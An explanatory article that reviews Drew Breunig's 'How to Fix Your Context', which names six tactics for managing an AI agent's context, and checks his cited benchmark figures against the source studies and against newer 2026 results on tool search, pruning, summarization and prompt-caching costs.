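# Drew Breunig's "How to Fix Your Context": six tactics for managing what an AI agent reads

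## The post, the failures it addresses and how it spread

*How to Fix Your Context* is a blog post that Drew Breunig published on 26 June 2025. It lists six tactics for controlling the text an AI agent reads while it works: retrieval, tool loadout, quarantine, pruning, summarization and offloading. Breunig writes about technology, data and AI on his website. In *The State of Context Engineering*, a 2026 conference talk about the same tactics, he introduced himself as a co-founder of Cmpnd, a startup that works on DSPy, a framework for writing programs that call language models. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, introduced him on its podcast as a strategist at the Overture Maps Foundation.

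### What an agent reads

A language model retains nothing between calls. Beyond what it learned in training, it can use only the text that a program sends with each call, known as the context. The context may include instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier steps. Models read it in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token.

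The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at one call. Around 2024 it grew from about 128,000 in models such as GPT-4o to a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout followed with ten million. Breunig recalls the hope at the time that builders could stop choosing what to include and put everything in.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Suppose a user asks one to repair a failing program. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, assembles a context from the standing instructions, the user's request and a set of tool definitions. A tool definition is a short text describing what a tool does and how to call it. One might describe a tool that opens a file and needs the file's name. The model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again with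 the whole context. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer instead of a tool call. After fifty steps, the context holds fifty results, including those from wrong guesses and dead ends, and the tool definitions have taken up room at every step whether or not the model used the tools.

Resending the same text costs money, so providers offer prompt caching, a discount on text they have already processed. The discount applies only while the start of the context stays unchanged, so tidying a context can also cost money. If a harness deletes a passage near the top, the provider charges full price for everything after it.

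### Four ways a long context fails

Breunig had described the problem four days earlier, on 22 June 2025, in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, a post that he and others usually call "How Long Contexts Fail". He gave names to four failures:

- Context poisoning: a hallucination or other error gets into the context, and later steps keep referring to it.
- Context distraction: the context grows so long that the model leans on it too heavily and neglects what it learned in training.
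- Context confusion: superfluous material in the context lowers the quality of the response.
- Context clash: new information or tools conflict with something already in the context.

His evidence for poisoning and distraction comes from a video game. In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer with no tie to Google, began streaming an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play *Pokémon Blue*. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the runs. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes he wants tea, an item that does not exist in *Pokémon Blue*. The agent set out to get the tea several times and spent "many, many hours" on it, according to the report.

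Breunig tells this story in his 2026 talk as his favourite case of poisoning. He misnames the game as Pokémon Red, but the guard is the same in both versions. The error came from training data about the remakes and could then persist in several parts of the harness: a list of primary, secondary and tertiary goals, a summary of the history every 100 turns, and comments every 25 turns from another instance of Gemini. Google's team uses "context poisoning" only for an especially bad form of such fixation, in which misinformation has spread through several of these parts and takes a very long time to undo. The tea hunt doesn't show how much of the persistence came from the context, because the model's weights could have produced the same mistake again. For the next run, Zhang told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew of the game. This seems to have prevented several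 such hallucinations, though it may also have kept the agent from using some useful knowledge.

The evidence for distraction is weaker than Breunig's wording suggests. Google's team observed that as the context grew "significantly beyond 100k tokens" the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans, but they called the observation anecdotal and gave no counts. *How to Fix Your Context* presents this as a threshold, with "anything beyond 100,000 tokens" setting off the behaviour. In the 2026 talk Breunig said that Google had buried the remark in an appendix, but it appears in the main text, beside praise for the model's handling of long inputs. A separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to plan routes through mazes, often worked over more than 100,000 tokens and found paths of up to 150 actions, so length alone did not make the model fail. The repetition arose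 with a long record of the agent's own actions, and the idea that the model was neglecting its training is Breunig's inference. He also cites a study by the data company Databricks, in which correctness began to fall at around 32,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and sooner for smaller models.

The main example of confusion is a compressed version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which failed a query when given 46 tool definitions but succeeded with 19, although all 46 fit easily in its context window. Breunig also cites the Berkeley tool-calling leaderboard, on which every model sometimes calls a tool irrelevant to the request.

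Clash is supported by the most careful experiment. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. In one original, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers over the following messages. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across six tasks, 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the same instruction came in a single message. When the researchers sent all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording alone does not explain the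 drop.

Breunig misread the table when he reported that the score of OpenAI's o3 "dropped from 98.1 to 64.1". Those numbers are percentages of o3's single-message performance, averaged over the six tasks. The model kept 98.1% of that performance with the bulleted list and 64.1% with the pieces spread over several turns. Its actual scores fell from 86.4 to 53.0 on writing code, for example, and from 92.0 to 35.4 on database queries. The loss Breunig wanted to illustrate is real, at about 36% for this model.

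The user's pieces in these conversations are consistent with one another, but they conflict with the model's own earlier text. Models tended to answer before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on those answers. (Breunig discusses this under clash but calls the cause "context confusion", so his two terms are not sharply separated.) One follow-up test isolates the effect well. At the end of a split conversation, the simulated user restated every piece in one message. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but the same restatement with no conversation before it gave 90.9. The final message was complete and correct in both cases, so the earlier conversation accounts for the difference of about 14 points.

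### Newer evidence

Those results concern models from the first half of 2025 and earlier, and are now dated. For newer evidence, Breunig points to Camassa and Shiller's *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (2026), which tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They began each conversation with a standing instruction, such as to translate every question into Russian. They then added 1 to 50 prewritten turns in which the assistant did something else, such as translating into French. Finally, they asked a new question and checked whether the answer followed the instruction or the pattern in those turns.

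Every model failed to follow the instruction under at least some of the conditions. On tasks that called for a full response, Claude Opus 4.6 followed it 67% of the time, averaged across all lengths, and its rate fell to 50% or below at 22 contradicting turns. Gemma-3 12B, a small open model from Google, averaged 32% and reached that point at 4 turns. Larger models were not reliably better. Hermes-4 70B, nearly six times as large as that Gemma model, was at or below 50% after a single turn. Reasoning before answering helped a good deal. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% without reasoning and 92% with it, and with reasoning it stayed above 50% through 50 turns.

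*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) states in a summary that standard capability benchmarks do not predict this weakness well. The claim is well supported for the conditions in which the model only had to repeat a fixed phrase. For full responses, however, Camassa and Shiller found a positive correlation with an instruction-following benchmark (r = 0.55) that just missed statistical significance.

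Breunig presents the experiment as a demonstration of distraction. It fits clash at least as well, since the extra turns contradict the instruction. Each added turn increases both the length and the contradiction, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Histories of identical short outputs overrode the instruction sooner than histories of varied, longer ones. An agent's log of near-identical tool calls looks more like the identical short outputs, although Camassa and Shiller did not test agents.

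Two other papers from 2026 come closer to separating the effect of length from that of content. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* found that accuracy stayed about the same when repeated turns lengthened the conversation, but fell when the same number of turns changed what the user wanted. *SEQUOR*, which tests how well models keep to standing constraints over 50 turns, found some decline even when the user added nothing new. For a Gemini model, the decline was at most 12% in the easier settings, but reached 40% when new constraints kept being added to the old ones. These results suggest that added length does some harm, and that changing or accumulating demands do considerably more.

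### Six tactics and one thesis

Breunig rests all six tactics on a single claim: "Every token in the context influences the model's behavior, for better or worse." This is nearly a truism about how these models compute, because each token in the context can enter into the calculation of the next. The claim leaves open how much a given token matters. The premature answers in the study by Laban and colleagues mattered a great deal, far more than the repeated turns that left accuracy unchanged. Breunig's practical advice still holds. He wants builders to ask whether each thing in the context is "earning its keep", and the tactics are ways to act on the answer.

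| Tactic | What it changes | Failure it chiefly targets | Basis for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (RAG) | Adds only the relevant passages from a store of documents | Confusion | Interpretation |
| Tool loadout | Gives the model only the tool definitions the task needs | Confusion | Stated in the post |
| Context quarantine | Gives a subtask its own separate context | Distraction and confusion | Interpretation |
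| Context pruning | Deletes parts no longer needed and leaves the rest as it was | Confusion | Interpretation |
| Context summarization | Replaces accumulated history with a shorter text | Distraction | Stated in the post |
| Context offloading | Stores information outside the context for later use | Distraction | Interpretation |

Breunig says which failure a tactic addresses only for tool loadout and summarization. The other pairings are inferred from the reasons he gives for each tactic. For instance, he explains quarantine by saying that results improve when contexts are not too long and contain nothing irrelevant. Other pairings are possible, since quarantine can also keep contradictory material apart.

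The table does not include poisoning. Pruning could remove an error if someone or something recognizes it as one. Summarization could just as easily preserve it, and Google's team found misinformation in several parts of the Pokémon agent's context, including the summary. A summary can also omit important information, such as a constraint the user set at the start.

### Who took it up

Three days after the post appeared, the programmer Simon Willison recommended it in a weblog note with the same title (Willison, 2025). He connected its new terms to tools and practices developers already used. He had been referring to quarantine as sub-agents, the pattern in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and he saw a form of offloading in the plan files that coding agents write and update as they work through a large problem. He also mentioned research showing that more than 20 tools can confuse some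 models. The post gives a figure of 30 tools for one model and reports that another failed with 46 and succeeded with 19, but it does not give a limit of 20.

The timing helped the posts spread, because "context engineering" was just becoming a popular name for deciding what a model reads. On Hacker News, Willison, posting as simonw, called it a coincidence that Breunig's posts had arrived together with the buzzword. He stayed interested in Breunig's work, and Willison (2026) lists 21 posts under a tag with Breunig's name, one of them from August 2026.

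O'Reilly combined the two posts into one article, *Managing Your Context Is the Key to Successful Agents*, which repeats the misread o3 figures. In the passage on summarization, the article also replaces the quotation from Google's report, which included the caveat "albeit anecdotal", with an unqualified statement that the context becomes distracting beyond 100,000 tokens. The quotation still appears earlier in the article. O'Reilly also has a forthcoming book by Breunig, *The Context Engineering Handbook*. When he first discussed it with O'Reilly in June 2025, the editors asked how he knew it would not be obsolete within weeks. He replied that he did not know, but that giving clear and consistent instructions would stay hard however good the models became.

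LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, published a code repository based on the post. The repository, *how_to_fix_your_context*, borrows Breunig's title and demonstrates six techniques with the company's LangGraph framework. About three months after the repository was created, the tracking site SourcePulse counted 452 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) for it, a respectable number for teaching material but small compared with widely used software.

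A later set of LangChain sample notebooks, *context failure evals*, covers the failures using Breunig's names for them. The notebook on clash runs eight subagents with the same prompts in two arrangements. In the first, each subagent adds its raw results to a shared history, while in the second, each works in its own context and returns only a summary to a coordinator. LangChain reports that the separate contexts gave better accuracy and used about 50,000 tokens, compared with 300,000 for the shared history. The token figures come from one example run on a task that LangChain set up to show the failure, so they illustrate the tactic but don't measure its effect on other tasks.

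All of these people and companies cite Breunig or use his terms. Others recommend much the same methods without mentioning him, but the resemblance is little evidence of his influence. Anthropic's September 2025 guide, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, recommends compacting long histories, having agents keep notes outside the context and handing subtasks to subagents, but does not cite Breunig. He had taken his main examples of quarantine and offloading from Anthropic's earlier write-ups of its multi-agent research system and its "think" tool. The methods were in use before he listed them, and he mostly contributed the names and the habit of treating them as one set.

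### The tactics sixteen months later

Breunig returned to the list in October 2026, in a talk at the conference AGNTCon. He said that new problems had come up but the set of tools had stayed the same. He did, however, widen retrieval into "context augmentation" to include skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. In one of his examples, a company's agents had suddenly begun to perform badly. Its software was loading 600 skills for every engineer at startup, and he proposed a loadout as the remedy.

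Breunig says the larger change is that builders have increasingly moved the tactics into the harness, where users may not notice them. For example, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex remove old tool results in the early stages of compaction, the usual product name for summarization. To show how little code this takes, Breunig wrote an agent in about a dozen lines, then added loadout, quarantine, pruning and summarization with roughly 16 lines of changes.

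He also described two failures that he links to training models for long, independent work. He calls the first fighting the weights, in which a model does not do what it is asked because the request conflicts with its training. The second is context inertia, in which an agent keeps pursuing an idea despite evidence that it should stop. For context inertia, he again recommends tools from his earlier list.

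Breunig concluded that the builder's job is to choose what code decides and what the model decides. In his demonstration, the two share individual tasks. Code starts summarization once the history exceeds 20 messages, and a model writes the summary. For the loadout, code goes through the tools one by one, a small, fast model judges whether the request needs each one, and code keeps the top few. Breunig describes a general movement from model calls towards code. In his own example, however, a model still judges what is relevant, and he reports that the AI companies are moving in the opposite direction by training their models to operate the harness and manage their own context.

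## Choosing what enters the context: retrieval and tool loadout

The first two tactics control what goes into the context. Retrieval selects documents, and tool loadout selects tool definitions.

### How retrieval works

Suppose a company wants an agent to answer questions from a long staff manual. A typical retrieval system works in five steps:

1. A program splits the manual into passages, perhaps a few paragraphs each.
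2. It indexes the passages. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. An embedding index stores a list of numbers for each passage, which a small model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. When a question arrives, the program searches the index for passages that share the question's words or have similar numbers.
4. It ranks the candidates, sometimes with a second model that reads the question and a passage together.
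5. It inserts the top few passages into the context beside the question.

The first two steps happen once, and the others happen for every question. Embedding search can match "time off" with a passage about annual leave, while keyword search is better for exact names and codes. Many systems use both, although the education company Towards AI kept keyword search in its tutor longer than embedding search.

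Breunig gave retrieval only a few sentences because so much had already been written about it. He observed that people claim "RAG is dead" every time context windows get much larger. He replied that a larger window lets a builder add more irrelevant text, and "the junk will influence your response". Four days earlier, however, he had written that very large windows do suit summarizing and finding facts. People often use retrieval to find facts, so in those cases the argument for it rests more on cost than on accuracy.

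### The same search, applied to tools

"Loadout" comes from video games, where it means the weapons and equipment a player picks before a level. In the simplest version of tool loadout Breunig describes, a program indexes tool definitions the way retrieval indexes passages, searches them with the user's request and gives the model only the closest matches.

For example, if an agent has 100 tool definitions of 300 tokens each, they add 30,000 tokens to every call. A loadout of 8 adds 2,400. Over fifty calls, the full set adds 1.5 million tokens and the loadout adds 120,000, before any caching discount.

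Real definitions can be longer. Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Each service runs a "server" that offers a group of tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup with five common servers, including GitHub and Slack, and 58 tools in total. The definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. Arcade, a company that runs tools for other firms' agents, had 8,252 tools in its catalogue in September 2026, with definitions totalling about 1.76 million tokens.

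### Checking the figures in the post

Breunig's thresholds of 30 and 100 tools come from RAG-MCP, a system that Tiantian Gan and Qiyao Sun described in 2025. To test models on long lists, Gan and Sun set 20 web-search tasks and listed between 1 and 11,100 MCP servers, only one of which could do the task. The success rate was above 90% when that server was below about position 30 in the list and inconsistent from 31 to 70. Beyond about 100, most attempts failed.

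Breunig overstated that result when he wrote that the model was "virtually guaranteed to fail" beyond 100 tools. He also named DeepSeek-v3 as the model tested, when Gan and Sun tested Alibaba's Qwen-max and used DeepSeek-v3 to grade the answers. The items in the list were servers rather than single tools. As *MCP-Zero* (2025) describes it, RAG-MCP matches a request to a whole server and then supplies all of that server's tools, so a limit of 30 servers could mean far more than 30 tools.

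The claim of "as much as 3x" better selection is accurate. In a separate comparison, the model chose correctly 43.1% of the time with RAG-MCP, against 13.6% when it received every description and 18.2% after a simple keyword filter. It still chose wrongly more than half the time with RAG-MCP. RAG-MCP also passed on only the single best match, so the result doesn't test loadouts of up to 30 tools. Prompts fell from 2,134 tokens to 1,084 on average. Even 2,134 tokens leaves little room for a long list of definitions, so this comparison is weak evidence about very large tool sets.

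The second paper, *Less is More* (Paramanayakam, Karatzas and colleagues, 2024), concerns small models that run on a device instead of a server. The model first describes the ideal tools for the request, with no tools in its context. If a user asks for the weather in New York and a translation into French, it might describe one tool that fetches weather data and another that translates. An embedding search then finds the real tools, or clusters of tools often used together, that are closest to those descriptions. If the matches are poor or the tool call fails, the model gets the full list instead.

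This paper is also the source of the example in which a compressed Llama 3.1 8B failed with 46 tools and succeeded with 19. The example was a single query, but Breunig writes in *How to Fix Your Context* that the model "fails a benchmark". He also writes that the method improved the model's performance by 44% on the Berkeley leaderboard's test, but Paramanayakam and colleagues report that its success rate rose *to* 44.2%. For four compressed versions of the model without the method, they list success rates between 20.4% and 44.4%, so the size of the gain depends on which version is the baseline.

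The savings of 18% in power and 77% in time came from Mistral-8b, whose accuracy did not improve. Fewer tools were only part of the cause, because the method also halved the context window from 16,000 tokens to 8,000. In the single-query example, which separates the two changes, going from 46 tools to 19 cut the time from 30 seconds to 20 but the power only from 27 watts to 26. Halving the window then cut the time to 17 seconds and the power to 22 watts. On the harder of the two benchmarks, some versions of Mistral-8b took 10% longer with the method.

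The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tests whether models call the right tool with the right inputs. Breunig saw in its third version that every model did worse when it had more than one tool, and that the drop was larger for smaller models. The test also includes requests for which no tool is relevant, so the correct response is to call nothing. The results are good evidence that extra tools can cause errors, but they don't establish how many tools it takes.

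### From a search to a product

In his October 2026 talk, Breunig chooses the loadout by having a small model judge each tool in turn instead of searching. He used a decision model called Jev, and says that a small language model would also work. Reading the request and the tool's definition together should catch matches that comparing embeddings misses, but the number of judgements grows with the catalogue. Arcade therefore searches first. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's system picks candidates by keywords and embeddings, then has a second model read the task together with each leading candidate. The ranking takes a median of 131 milliseconds.

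Model providers have built the tactic into their platforms. With the tool search feature that Anthropic released in November 2025, the developer still sends every tool definition but marks most of them as deferred. The context starts with a search tool of about 500 tokens and any tools the developer wants always available. When Claude searches, the platform adds the three to five definitions that match. In Anthropic's example, the context before any work begins shrinks from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. (Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, but those totals imply 89%.) In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, but only from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Anthropic sees less benefit for libraries of fewer than ten tools.

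OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a similar feature for GPT-5.4 and later models. Developers can group functions into namespaces, such as one for customer records, and the model at first receives only each group's name and description. OpenAI advises keeping each group under ten functions. Developers can also defer loading individual functions, but this saves less because each function's name and description stay in the context. VentureBeat, citing OpenAI's figures, reported that tool search cut token use by 47% on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected and left accuracy unchanged.

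Skills also usually load in two stages. The agent starts with each skill's name and a short description, and opens the full instructions only when it needs them. This saves context, but the descriptions still take up space. If each one took 50 tokens, the 600 skills in Breunig's story of the struggling company would occupy 30,000 tokens at startup. He does not say whether the software loaded descriptions or full texts, and he gives no results from before and after filtering, so the story is a plausible warning but doesn't measure the effect of filtering.

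### Do large tool sets still harm current models?

Even when Breunig wrote, not all models were nearly certain to fail with 100 tools. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models that were already available then. GPT-4o-mini found the right tool 98.2% of the time among 10 tools and 88.2% among 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined by about the same amount. A ten-point loss is far from near-certain failure, though it matters, particularly over many steps.

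For newer models, narrowing the set of tools has a smaller effect on accuracy and sometimes lowers it. *TRACER* (2026) compares a selection of 5 tools with a full set of 128. Three of four models chose tools better with the selection, including GPT-5.4, which gained 4.7 points, while Grok-4 did about equally well either way. On a banking test, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 both did better with the full set, by at least 3.4 and 2.1 points respectively.

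*ToolMATH* (2026) found that adding five irrelevant tools lowered Claude 4.6's score by only 0.6 points and GPT-5's not at all. This doesn't settle whether irrelevant tools do harm, because the models could solve most of the test's mathematics problems without tools. GPT-5 called a tool on about 5% of them, and still scored 99.0% when the useful tools were missing.

The most realistic comparison comes from Arcade, which sells the system being tested. Partee and colleagues gave agents office workflows across services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The agents either had all 100 tools listed in their context or had to search for them. The full list did not measurably reduce completion for either of the two agents. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 276 of 327 sessions with search and 273 with the full list. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5, completed 74 of 81 with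 search and 76 with the full list.

Compared with loading the full tool list, search reduced input tokens by 17% with Codex and 40% with Claude Code. In the Claude Code runs, the search system also kept large tool results out of the conversation, which accounts for an unknown part of the saving. The total bill fell by 22% for Claude Code and by 5.5% for Codex, though the Codex difference is small enough to be chance. Each search adds another call to the model, so frequent searching can cancel the benefit. Codex workflows with one search used a median of 28% less input than with the full list, but those with three used 32% more. Short lookups among 8 to 37 tools also used more input with search. According to the company's own cost model, a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools. This is close to Breunig's threshold of 30, though the reasons for the two thresholds differ.

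### When a needed tool is missing

An agent cannot call a tool whose definition it never received, and the more tools a task needs, the more likely a search is to miss one. If a search finds each needed tool 95% of the time, and the misses are independent, it finds all the tools for a five-tool task only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a hit rate of 97.1% when retrieving 3 of 121 tools. If that rate applied to each tool, the search would find all five 86% of the time.

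Measured results on harder requests are much worse. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) tested retrieval on 345 requests from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The median request required six tools. Plain keyword and embedding searches put every required tool in their top 16 results for at most 6.4% of requests. COLT, a retriever trained on 90 labelled requests from the same apps, reached 32.8%. AnyTool, in which a language model explores the catalogue step by step, reached 30.1% without such training, but typically needed 31 model calls and about five minutes per request.

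COLT found about 70% of the required tools on average. If its misses had been independent, it would have found every tool for a six-tool request about 12% of the time. The true figure is higher, though still low, so the misses seem to be concentrated in the harder requests.

Zhang then ran an agent on 60 of these tasks with the 16 tools COLT selected. The agent solved all 21 tasks for which COLT had included every required tool, but only 2 of the other 39. Difficulty explains only part of this gap, because the same agent solved 26 of those 39 when given exactly the required tools. Across the 60 tasks, the agent also used about twice as many prompt tokens with COLT's selections as with the exact sets, because it kept trying to work around missing tools. Zhang did not test the agent with the full catalogue, which at about 65,000 tokens would have fitted in the context.

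The missing tool is often one that the request doesn't mention. AnyTool usually found the tool a request named but stopped before finding the tools that supply its inputs. For instance, an agent that must edit an issue in a tracker first needs a tool that finds the issue. Of the 1,181 tools in Arcade's own toolkits, Partee and colleagues counted 504 that need an identifier from an earlier call. Breunig's small model may have the same weakness, since it evaluates each tool separately.

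Letting the agent search again reduces the danger. Zhang's agent could not ask for more tools, but agents using the commercial products can. In the Codex sessions that Partee and colleagues ran, the first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 cases, although it had only 100 tools to search. Nearly all the misses happened because the agent had not asked about some part of the task. How well search works therefore depends heavily on the model using it. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares systems that list every tool with systems that make the agent search for them. Zhang reports that replacing GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-5.1 in this benchmark lowered success by 11.9 points with full lists and by 37.6 points with search.

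### Changing the tool list during a run

Tool definitions normally sit near the start of the context, so adding or removing one during a run loses the prompt caching discount on what follows. Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, objected to changing the tool list for this reason in 2025. It also warned that the model can get confused if the history refers to tools whose definitions have been removed. Manus instead keeps every definition in place and restricts which tools the model can choose. While the model is generating a tool's name, the harness blocks the names it does not currently allow. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* mentions an "allowed tools list", which also lets a developer narrow the choice without editing the definitions.

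This method preserves the cache and prevents forbidden tool calls, but it leaves all 30,000 tokens from the earlier example in the context and cannot work for a catalogue as large as Arcade's.

A builder can avoid the problem by choosing the loadout once, before the first call. This works for an agent with a narrow job, but fails if the agent turns out to need another tool halfway through. The alternative is to append tools later. OpenAI places newly found definitions at the end of the context, so the text before them stays the same and the discount still applies. Anthropic likewise keeps deferred tools out of the initial prompt and adds them only after a search.

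Appending helps when adding tools, but not when removing them. OpenAI warns that changing the set of loaded tools breaks the cache from that point on, so a long run with many searches will tend to accumulate definitions it no longer needs. Breunig's 2026 demonstration uses neither remedy and picks a new loadout for each user request, which can lose the caching discount whenever the selection changes.

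## Cutting what has accumulated: pruning and summarization

Even with well-chosen documents and tools, an agent's context fills up as it works. Pruning deletes parts of the context and leaves the rest word for word, while summarization replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version written by a model. If an agent has read a 300-line error log, pruning might keep only the last ten lines, while summarization might reduce the log to "the build failed because a library was missing." The summary is more useful if it is correct, but the model can get it wrong.

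### Pruning a document for a question

Breunig's example of a pruning tool is Provence, a small model (1.75 GB) made for question answering. It reads a question and a document together and deletes the sentences that aren't relevant to the question. Breunig gave it the Wikipedia article on Alameda, California, and asked what his options were for leaving the city. Provence removed 95% of the article, and Breunig wrote that it "nailed it". This was one test, and he didn't compare answers based on the full article with answers based on the pruned version.

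*Provence* (2025) makes that comparison on several question sets, with a language model grading the answers. On biomedical questions, the full text scored 80.7, and Provence scored between 80.1 and 80.6 after removing 49% to 69% of it. On questions about course syllabuses, the score fell from 52.9 to between 47.8 and 51.0 after cuts of 61% to 77%. On a third set, the score rose slightly, from 93.5 to at least 94.4. LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens regardless of the question, did much worse with cuts of about 74%, scoring 72.6 on the biomedical questions and 37.4 on the syllabuses. Provence can therefore remove half or more of a document with little loss in answer quality, though the cut in Breunig's trial was deeper than any of these.

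Provence requires the question in advance, so it works better on a document the agent will consult once than on the agent's history. A sentence in the history that is irrelevant now may matter ten steps later.

### Pruning an agent's history

Harnesses often prune history by age instead. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) test a typical rule in the open-source coding agent OpenCode. After each turn, the harness keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of the most recent tool results. It replaces each older result with a short note that the content has been cleared. The tool's name and inputs remain, so the agent can still see what it did and repeat the call if necessary. The harness prunes only when this would free at least 20,000 tokens.

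In his 2026 demonstration, Breunig uses a small model to check whether each past turn is still needed. He warns readers to "mind your prompt caching", because deleting turns can lose the caching discount.

He also recommends storing the context in labelled parts, such as instructions, goals, documents and history, and joining them into one text only when calling the model. The harness can then prune or summarize the history without changing the user's instructions. He gave this advice in passing in 2025, but later tests suggest it may be his most important point about pruning and summarization.

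### How summarization works

Summarization usually takes four steps:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the context and acts when they reach a threshold, often 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. It asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarize the work so far. The prompt typically asks for the goal, progress, decisions and next steps.
3. It discards the history and puts the summary in its place. Some harnesses also keep the most recent messages.
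4. It calls the model with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Before harnesses summarized context automatically, people whose chats neared the limit asked the chatbot for a recap and pasted it into a new session. The Gemini agent's play became repetitive beyond 100,000 tokens, which Breunig saw as a reason to summarize well before the limit. He calls summarization "easy to do, but hard to perfect", because the builder must work out what a particular agent needs to keep. He suggests making it a separate stage that the builder can test and improve. In 2026 he added a variation in which a small model first discards irrelevant turns and a larger one summarizes the rest. He says this makes the summary more useful, but gives no measurements.

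### Where cutting helped

The strongest result in favour of both tactics comes from a test on expense reports. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues at Microsoft had GPT-5 enter hotel receipts in the company's Dynamics 365 accounting software. The agent had to split each receipt into lines, typically eight, and give each line the right category and amount. A task counted as complete only if the unallocated amount reached exactly zero. The researchers ran 50 such tasks five times under each of three arrangements.

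| What the agent saw | Receipts completed | Tokens per 50 tasks | Hours per 50 tasks | Failures from outdated form data | Failures from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 14.6 | 34 | 9 |
| Last 5 tool calls and results | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 5.4 | 6 | 18 |
| Last 5, plus a summary | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 5.8 | 4 | 3 |

The failure counts from all five runs suggest why. Each tool result contained a snapshot of the form, and most snapshots were soon out of date. With the full history, the agent sometimes acted on an old snapshot, for example by adding a room charge it had already entered. Pruning prevented most of these errors but also removed the running balance, so the agent more often stopped before finishing. A few lines of summary listing the forms opened and the charges added largely solved that problem.

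The same order held for travel receipts and for meals and gifts. It also held for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 88.0% of the hotel tasks with the full history, 92.0% with pruning, and 94.5% with pruning and summarization. But pruning raised that model's running time from 6.2 hours to 10.7, even though the model used 39% fewer tokens. Lodha and colleagues don't explain the increase. They report token counts but not costs, so their figures don't show how much money pruning saved.

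### Where cutting hurt

Towards AI's tests of its course tutor suggest the opposite. In *Context Engineering in 2026*, Bouchard describes a simulated student who stated some facts at the start, such as "My weak topic is RAG evaluation." After ten turns of real course questions, the student asked something that depended on those facts, such as which topic to study that evening. The company compared keeping the full history with the setup its students were then using, which cleared tool results beyond 5,000 tokens and summarized older turns once the conversation passed 30,000 tokens.

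With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the tutor recalled the planted facts 92% of the time with the full history and 38% with the summarizing setup. The full history also cost less, $0.11 per turn instead of $0.24, and responses began sooner. In an earlier round, the tutor recalled 58% of the facts with the summarizing setup, but a language model that wasn't told which setup produced the replies rated 97% to 99% of them good. It approved every reply in which the tutor had demonstrably forgotten the student's facts, so a builder who checked only the general quality of the answers would have missed the problem.

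The earlier round had one trial per setup and the later one had two, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The direction of the result is more certain, because a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also had higher recall with the full history (95%) than with summarizing first (32%).

Limiting the length of each tool result when it first arrived worked much better. In three trials with DeepSeek, it cut costs by 38% and left recall unchanged. (Bouchard gives the costs as $0.189 and $0.117 per turn, but these are about 30 times his other figures for that model and look like costs per conversation. The percentage is the same either way.) Because the harness never changes a result after shortening it, the start of the context stays the same and the caching discount continues to apply.

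### When a summary saves money

The summarizing setup sent about 41% fewer tokens than the full history but cost twice as much. With the full history, the provider charged the cached rate for 87% of the input, but each summary invalidated the cache. The tutor also had to look up material again after the harness cleared it.

As a simplified example of when summarization saves money, suppose the history is 100,000 tokens long, the summary is 10,000, and cached text costs a tenth of the full price.

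- Resending the history costs as much as 10,000 full-price tokens per call.
- Writing the summary means reading the history once more. This costs 100,000 if the summarizing call cannot use the cache, or 10,000 if it can.
- The first call with the summary costs 10,000, because the text is new. Later calls cost 1,000 each.

Summarization becomes cheaper from the thirteenth call if the summarizing call cannot use the cache, and from the third if it can, ignoring the price of generating the summary and of any new messages. Summarizing again before that point loses money each time. Bouchard writes that with DeepSeek's 50-fold discount, a summary must shrink the context more than 50-fold to break even. This is true only for the first call after the summary, because the provider then caches the summary too.

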